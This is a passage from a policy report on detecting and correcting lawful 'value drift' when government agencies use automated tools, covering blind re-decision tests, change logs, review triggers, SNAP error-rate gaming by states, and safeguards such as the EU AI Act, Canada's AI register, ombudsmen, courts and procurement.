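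McNemar's test gives the probability of such a lopsided split if the tool made no difference. It divides the difference between the numbers of each kind of flip by the square root of their sum, which here is 20 ÷ √28, or about 3.8. Anything beyond about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test has several versions, and the choice matters when few cases flip. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested before and after a transplant, where seven changed one way and one the other. The traditional exact test gave a p-value of 0.070, while the mid-p test gave 0.039. The paper recommends the mid-p test because the exact test is too cautious. In the housing example the mid-p value is about 0.0001, so the choice makes no practical difference.

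The test measures only the net change, so an office should always report both kinds of flip. If 24 cases lost an exception and another 24 gained one, the net change would be zero and the test would detect nothing, even though the tool had changed the outcome for 48 households. This is roughly what happened in Yorke's experiment, where none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

Someone should also read the 28 files, because the gap is good evidence that the tool's output changed decisions, but not that it made them worse. The output may have included savings that the officials who didn't see it overlooked.

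Deciding 400 cases twice for this check takes about 270 hours, or seven weeks of one official's time, at 20 minutes per decision. A sample of 100 cases would take a quarter of that time, but with the same pattern of flips, the interval would widen to about 0 to 10 points.

### Rare exceptions

If an office grants exceptions in only 1% of claims, a random sample of 400 will contain about four, too few to learn much from. The office can instead oversample the cases where an exception is most likely and correct for this afterwards. Yorke did the same with rare policy topics, taking 60 questions from most topics and weighting each question by how common its topic was.

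Suppose 1,000 of an office's 10,000 claims mention illness, debt or bereavement. The office samples 200 of these and 200 of the remaining 9,000. It finds a net loss of 20 exceptions in the first sample (10%) and one in the second (0.5%). The overall loss is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 1.5% of claims. The single case in the second sample represents 45 claims and accounts for almost a third of that estimate, so the result is less certain than it looks. The office also has to choose the claims for the first group without using the tool's score, or it will miss the people the tool overlooks.

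### Officials who already think like the tool

Hiding a tool's advice for an afternoon doesn't undo the effects of years of working with it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call one part of this problem the "skilling effect", the difference in results between people who have just lost a tool they were used to and people who never had it. The effect could be good or bad, since a tool might teach its users something. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how users adapt to a tool.

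In the larger housing office, officials granted exceptions in 4% of cases with the tool and 9% when it was hidden. If officials who had never used the tool would have granted them in 12%, the full change would be eight points, but the blind check would detect only five. It would miss the other three because they come from a change in the officials' own judgment, which remains when the tool is hidden.

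Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. A large agency could keep one team off the tool for a year. This could be unfair to some claimants, though it is hard to tell which group would be worse off until the results are known.

A smaller agency can use its baseline cases by having today's officials decide 200 old files without the tool, then comparing their decisions with the original ones. If the earlier officials granted 24 exceptions and today's officials grant 18, the exception rate has fallen from 12% to 9%. New training or a new manager may explain the drop, but the office knows to look for a cause.

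The old files can also serve as vignettes, the short written cases that researchers use to test how people decide. All officials get the same case, except for one detail that varies between groups. For example, the office might mention a bereavement in the first line of a letter for half of its officials and in the last line for the rest, then check whether the second group still notices it. Vignettes are cheap and allow clean comparisons, but people may be more careful or more generous with an invented claimant than with the twentieth real one of the day.

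### What staff no longer do

Staff can report changes that leave no record. Questions about particular acts are more useful than a general question about whether staff like the tool, which will mostly produce opinions. The office can ask when they last phoned a claimant about a missing document, or what they used to read before a decision and now skip. It can check some of the answers against its telephone records.

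*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is based on long-term observation of caseworkers at a Wisconsin child welfare agency, where an algorithm assessed every case for the risk that the child would re-enter the system. The study maps the "life of a case" and marks each decision and each algorithm along the way. An office could draw the same kind of map before and after it introduces a tool and ask staff which steps have disappeared.

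An organisation checking whether its values are shifting should include former staff, since those who disliked the change may have left first. It should also ask about tools that it didn't provide. Participants in the NIST workshops said that employers often don't know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", in which people change their behaviour because they use a system. The participants' comments dealt with the human side of monitoring more often than the published literature did, and Rao and colleagues suggest that this side may be relatively underexplored.

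### A log of every change

When an indicator moves, the office needs to know what else changed that week. It should keep a log of each change to the model, prompt, threshold or manual, with the date, author, reason and expected effect. The log should include changes to manuals because a sentence of guidance can matter as much as a new model, as it did for Australia's aged care assessors. Software teams have long kept such records for code, but Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across different systems.

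Yorke's experiment shows why prompts need the same treatment. Organisations commonly send an output to a person when the model's confidence score falls below a threshold. Yorke applied a threshold of 0.99 to all eight versions of the instructions. It would have sent 36.0% of the standard version's outputs to a person, but only 0.9% when the instructions told the model to reason step by step first. The way Yorke extracted the score may explain much of this difference, because the score sometimes came from a point before the model's final answer. But an office could make the same mistake, and a small edit to a prompt would then nearly eliminate human review without anyone changing the threshold.

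The log should identify the exact version of the model. Yorke used the provider's general name for the model, which can refer to different versions over time. Yorke also repeated the standard test five months after the original, so it was impossible to separate the effect of different instructions from the effect of changes in the model. Yorke also lost the raw outputs of the first experiment when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them. UK transparency records may not supply missing model details, because their template lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

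After each change, the office can run the baseline cases through the old and new versions and read those where the answers differ. It first has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Two runs of Yorke's standard version, with identical settings, disagreed on 2.78% of questions on average. For this reason, one document Yorke examined, a guide from public audit offices, recommends running the same prompt several times.

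An overall pass mark is not enough to detect a shift in values. One UK testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to rate more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If 6% of claimants' letters mention hardship, a model could omit it from every summary and still score 94%.

### Deciding in advance what triggers a review

A manager who sees exceptions fall can usually think of an innocent explanation, and it may be right. If the office has already agreed what counts as a warning, someone has to check the explanation. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" of this kind, but they also said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do about an anomaly. A trigger should therefore name an action and a person. The housing office might start with these, all of which are invented:

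| Signal | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship exceptions | Outside the chart's limits, or eight months on one side of the average | A senior caseworker reads 50 recent files |
| Blind re-decision | The whole 95% interval is above 2 points in either direction | The person who signed the values statement orders a review |
| New model or prompt | More than 5% of baseline results change | The office keeps the old version until someone has read the changed cases |
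| Complaint with documents showing that an automated step used wrong facts | A single case | An official with power to reverse the decision checks it within a week |

Triggers should respond to rises as well as falls, because a sudden rise in exceptions could mean favouritism. They will also produce false alarms. If an office watches 20 unrelated indicators and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The first response should therefore take little effort, such as reading some files, with a full review reserved for signals that persist or appear in several indicators.

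Complaints can trigger a review much more readily, because one well-documented complaint can expose a fault that affects many people. Mr D's lawyer sent Home Affairs the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told him to apply again, then rejected two applications. Mr D had been suspended from his job because his visa was cancelled, and his family had no income. When he complained, the department told him not to keep making fresh complaints. It already had the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful, but it took over two months to correct the error.

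An organisation can respond to a confirmed problem in ways that range from retraining staff to switching the tool off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several steps in between, such as recalibrating the model, redesigning an alert or limiting where people use the tool, and recommends documenting the reasons for each decision. Who carries out the review also matters. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed often described relations between project teams and compliance staff as adversarial, and some project teams cut back their plans before compliance staff saw them. Officials who had worked in mixed steering groups reported fewer difficulties. Many staff were already overloaded and saw evaluating tools as a further burden, so an office that wants honest monitoring has to give people time for it.

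### When the measure becomes a target

The best-documented warning about monitoring comes from American food stamps, now called SNAP, which have one of the largest case audits anywhere. According to the Department of Agriculture (USDA), states review about 50,000 cases a year and the department reviews about half of those again. The reviews are used to calculate each state's error rate, and for years states with low rates could earn bonuses.

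Some states found it easier to lower their reported error rates than to make better decisions. Harden, who presented an audit by the USDA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) to the Senate agriculture committee, said that states had used consultants and error review committees to deal with individual errors in the sample instead of improving how they decided eligibility. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes a settlement over practices that had lowered Wisconsin's reported error rate and earned it bonuses for three years. Virginia had already agreed to pay over $7 million in a similar case. USDA OIG (2021) lists one of the practices, which was to give error cases extra scrutiny "with the goal of overturning" the error.

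Extra scrutiny biases a measured error rate if only some cases get it. Suppose a state's reviewers find errors in 60 of 1,000 cases. They are wrong about 20 of these, and they miss 20 real errors among the other 940. The two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the reported rate of 6% is correct. If the state then rechecks only the 60, it will remove the 20 false errors and report 4%, although its decisions are no better. The problem was widespread. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* says the department found data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for 2015.

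Blind re-decisions would be open to the same manipulation if managers' bonuses depended on a small gap. In the housing example, a manager could send the 24 lost exceptions back for review and persuade the panel that eight of them were never deserved. The gap would fall from five points to three without anyone rechecking the 360 cases that both officials refused. To prevent this, people outside the manager's team should draw the sample and choose the officials, and every case should get the same number of reviews.

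## Which laws and oversight bodies can correct the change?

An agency that measures a shift in its values can still decide to accept it. Outsiders can sometimes overrule that decision, but many of their powers apply only when someone has broken a rule. In the invented housing office, the hardship clause stayed in force after the office adopted the new form, and no official disobeyed it. The form is therefore a good test of any safeguard. To pass, the safeguard would have to bring the lost exceptions to the attention of someone who could restore them.

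Much depends on what sets a safeguard off, and on whether it examines cases one at a time or together.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Each decision | Single cases |
| Impact assessment | A tool's first use, and later changes the agency notices | Expected effects across many cases |
| Public register | The agency's own disclosure | Descriptions of tools |
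| Ombudsman | Usually a complaint | A single case, sometimes followed by a wider inquiry |
| Court | A lawsuit | A single decision, or a rule that affects many people |
| Purchasing contract | A purchase or renewal | The tool's specification |
| Notice and comment | A proposed rule | Expected effects across many cases |

### Human oversight duties

Legislators often require a person to stay involved when government uses software to make decisions. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Some ban decisions made by software alone, some require that officials remain free to depart from a tool's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls human involvement the default answer among American policymakers, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

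Green objects that people can't do the job these policies give them. The policies also cause harm by making a flawed tool look safe to adopt. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to be watching it.

The child protection research suggests that this view is too pessimistic about officials who have enough time and information of their own. But providing both costs money, and a law that only requires a human decision doesn't guarantee either.

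Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. An agency could get evidence about its oversight by planting wrong outputs in a trial and counting how many its officials catch. The choice of errors would matter, because Allegheny's staff were good at noticing scores that were too low but worse at noticing scores that were too high. A trial that planted only scores that were too low would have made their oversight look better than it was.

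The main objection to requiring proof first is that it holds new tools to a standard the old practice never met. Nobody made the Dutch grants department prove that its officials treated women fairly. Waiting for proof can also hurt people. In the Colorado trial, children whose caseworkers could see a score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A randomised pilot would reduce this problem because some people would get the benefit while the evidence was being collected.

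Even oversight that has been shown to work would probably miss a lawful shift, because officials see one case at a time. Suppose a tool cuts the rate of hardship exceptions from 6% to 3%. A caseworker who decides 80 claims a month would go from granting about five exceptions to granting two or three, and could easily attribute the drop to chance. Green's public review would not help if the shift began after the agency adopted the tool.

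### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. An agency using such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. This is stricter than merely requiring a human somewhere in the process, but it doesn't require evidence that these people catch errors.

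The duty to monitor the system comes closer to catching value drift. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a summary on an official EU help site, explains that agencies must monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when AI assists a decision about them. But agencies monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which come from the supplier. A supplier can warn that accuracy may fall, but is unlikely to know how often one office used to make exceptions. An agency that deletes its logs after six months also can't use them to detect a two-year decline in exceptions.

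Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what the assessment has to describe:

- how and for how long the agency will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

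The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The agency must update the information if it "considers" that any of it has changed. This wording is weak because an agency whose values have drifted may sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and similar tools because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. In 2028, an agency could lower the threshold of an old risk score and argue that the design had not changed. The grace period also gives the agency a reason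 to delay redesigning a tool, even if a new design would be fairer.

The amendment also allows agencies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias in their tools, though it doesn't require them to look. Britain's DWP lacked the data to check its advances model for most kinds of bias, and an EU agency with the same problem may now have a lawful way around it. Under the amendment, an equality body that needs documents about a high-risk system asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the agency or the supplier if necessary. The equality body could use this power to investigate a pattern that nobody had complained about.

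Legal duties seem to affect what agencies do. In interviews with Schmitz and colleagues, German officials described oversight that was generally well established only where the law required it. Data protection staff could veto a project. The AI Act could give other kinds of oversight similar weight.

The Act probably would not cover the hardship form. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a form with fixed fields is even simpler. It is unclear whether more complicated programs are also excluded, because the amendment's list of AI technologies includes expert systems.

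### Canada's directive and register

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has regulated automated decisions in the federal government since 2019. It requires agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers a system's effects on rights, fairness and accountability, and to publish the results. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems.

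*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees. Few entries showed a completed impact assessment. It also cites a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a publicly available assessment. Some systems without an assessment may not have needed one, because the directive covers automated decision systems, and a translation program isn't one.

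A tool for staff can still influence decisions about the public. One system in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications under Canada's temporary foreign worker programme. If someone changed what counted as essential, the officers would read different facts under the same law. A border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods, but the register contains almost nothing about how officers treat the flags. They might be free to ignore a flag, or they might have to carry out a check.

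The register also covers only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Chinook, a widely criticized tool that immigration officials have used to process visa applications, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues studied the entries and not the systems in use, so a missing description of training or discretion doesn't prove that a department neglects either, but it does mean that outsiders can't check.

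A register would need figures as well as descriptions to reveal a lawful change. If each entry gave the share of people flagged, the share of recommendations overridden and the date of the last change to the model, a journalist could notice a sudden drop in overrides without waiting for a victim to come forward.

### Ombudsmen and the Robodebt recommendations

An ombudsman can criticise conduct that a court would have to accept. Under Australian law, the Commonwealth Ombudsman can make recommendations about actions that were "unlawful, unreasonable or unjust", so it can find fault with an agency that followed the rules. In one case, a computer wrongly cancelled Mr D's visa, and Home Affairs rejected his second application for a new one on the ground that nobody had revoked the cancellation. The Ombudsman accepted that this was factually correct but found it unreasonable, because the cancellation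 was unlawful.

Home Affairs agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations. Four concerned Mr D himself and included apologies and information about compensation, which the department had left him to find on its website. In the other two, the Ombudsman asked the department to review how it records tribunal decisions, why the correction took over two months, and whether its automated process had enough safeguards. The Ombudsman did not recommend searching for other people who had lost a visa in the same way.

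The Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding, as the health department's response on aged care showed. The Ombudsman can investigate a whole system, but the aged care inquiry began only after many people had complained. In the housing office, a claimant would have had to complain about a question that wasn't on the form.

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations that would go further. The first was a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to a review, and publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The second was a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. This body could compare thousands of decisions without first receiving a complaint or suspecting that anyone had broken the law.

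In November 2023 the Australian government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Almost three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not followed either of these two in its aged care assessments.

### South Africa's relief grant

Courts can correct the treatment of millions of people at once if the law itself gives the software its role. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the computer's decision as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. It could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received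 on someone else's behalf.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the scheme to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rand. The government itself had estimated that the target group was about 18.3 million people. The software doesn't explain the whole fall, because the government rewrote the regulations at the same time.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the process in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for August 2026, more than four years after the regulations took effect.

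The challengers benefited because the checks were in published regulations, which the court could strike down. They also benefited from South Africa's constitutional right to social assistance, which let the court test the regulations themselves and not just whether officials had followed them. If the checks had existed only in software settings, applicants would first have had to find out about them. In a country without a right to social assistance, they would also have needed another legal ground, such as discrimination.

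### Buying software as making policy

Agencies buy much of their software, so a purchasing team may decide what a tool does before any public debate begins. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that such purchases make policy. Designing a machine-learning system involves choosing its goals, how much risk is acceptable and how certain the system must be before it acts. If the agency treats the system as an ordinary purchase, the vendor makes those choices without public participation or a record of the reasons.

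Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies follow the kind of process that American administrative law expects for other policy decisions. An agency would bring in technical experts, give reasons for the important design choices and make the political ones visible to the public. If it didn't, a court could reject the result as arbitrary.

The argument applies to much government software. In the Canadian register, external vendors developed 38.1% of the systems, and Microsoft alone accounted for 46 systems. An agency can protect itself by contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to announce a new model in advance and keep the old one running until the agency has compared the two on its own cases. A small council has little bargaining power with a company of Microsoft's size, but a national government that buys for every council has more.

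A contract would not have saved the hardship exceptions if nobody had thought of them, because the supplier would have delivered exactly the form the office ordered. Under Mulligan and Bamberger's approach, the office would have had to explain why it chose the form's fields, and someone might then have asked what claimants used to write in their letters.

### Treating a new threshold as a new rule

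Mulligan and Bamberger point out that changes to a machine-learning system after an agency buys it also set policy. A legislature could therefore treat a new threshold or model as a new rule. The agency would have to publish the proposed change, invite comments and respond to them before the change took effect. Green would require public review before an agency adopts an algorithm, but not before every later change.

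A notice-and-comment requirement directly targets lawful changes. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 claims, lowering the threshold put 1,300 more honest people through a check. Under this requirement, the agency would have to disclose an estimate like this before lowering the threshold, and defend it.

Consultation would delay changes to the model. If it takes six months and the agency updates its model every three, the agency will always be behind. Delay can also prolong unfair treatment. DWP has promised to retrain its advances model, which refers older people disproportionately often, and a consultation would keep the old model running in the meantime. With a language model, the supplier might withdraw the old version before the consultation ended. Agencies would also have a reason to avoid the procedure. American law exempts interpretive rules and rules of internal procedure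 from notice and comment, and an agency would probably argue that a threshold falls under one of these exemptions.

Regulating the tool's effects would therefore make more sense than requiring comment on every change of model. The agency in the example could consult once on a range, such as checking between 200 and 400 honest people for every 10,000 claims, and then change the model overnight as long as it stayed within that range. The high threshold, with 300 false positives, would be allowed, while the low one, with 1,600, would need a new consultation. An urgent change that reduced the burden on claimants could take effect immediately, with the consultation afterwards. Publishing the range would also reveal little to fraudsters about which facts the model uses.

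This compromise appears to be untested, and it would protect only what the agency measures. A housing office that consulted on delays and false positives, but not on hardship exceptions, could stop granting them and stay within its range.

### Changes that no safeguard reaches

The hardest change to correct is one where each decision is defensible, few people complain and the tool doesn't legally count as AI. The hardship form is an example. The caseworker sees a complete file with nothing wrong in it, and neither an AI register nor the EU's rights assessment would cover the form. A claimant who knew about the clause could still sue, but a ruling on one claim might not change the form.

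Replacing the form with a language model would close only part of this gap. The office would then have to register and assess the model as an AI system, but if the model left a claimant's hardship out of a summary, the claimant would still receive a refusal that looked like any other.

Public auditors and parliamentary committees come closest to filling the gap, because they can choose what to examine without waiting for a complaint. But auditors usually look for money that an agency has wrongly spent, so they may miss an office that saves money by stopping hardship payments. They can also look for losses to claimants, as the National Audit Office did when it estimated how much DWP underpays people. However, an underpayment is money a person was legally entitled to, and when an exception is at the official's discretion, there may be no such sum to count.
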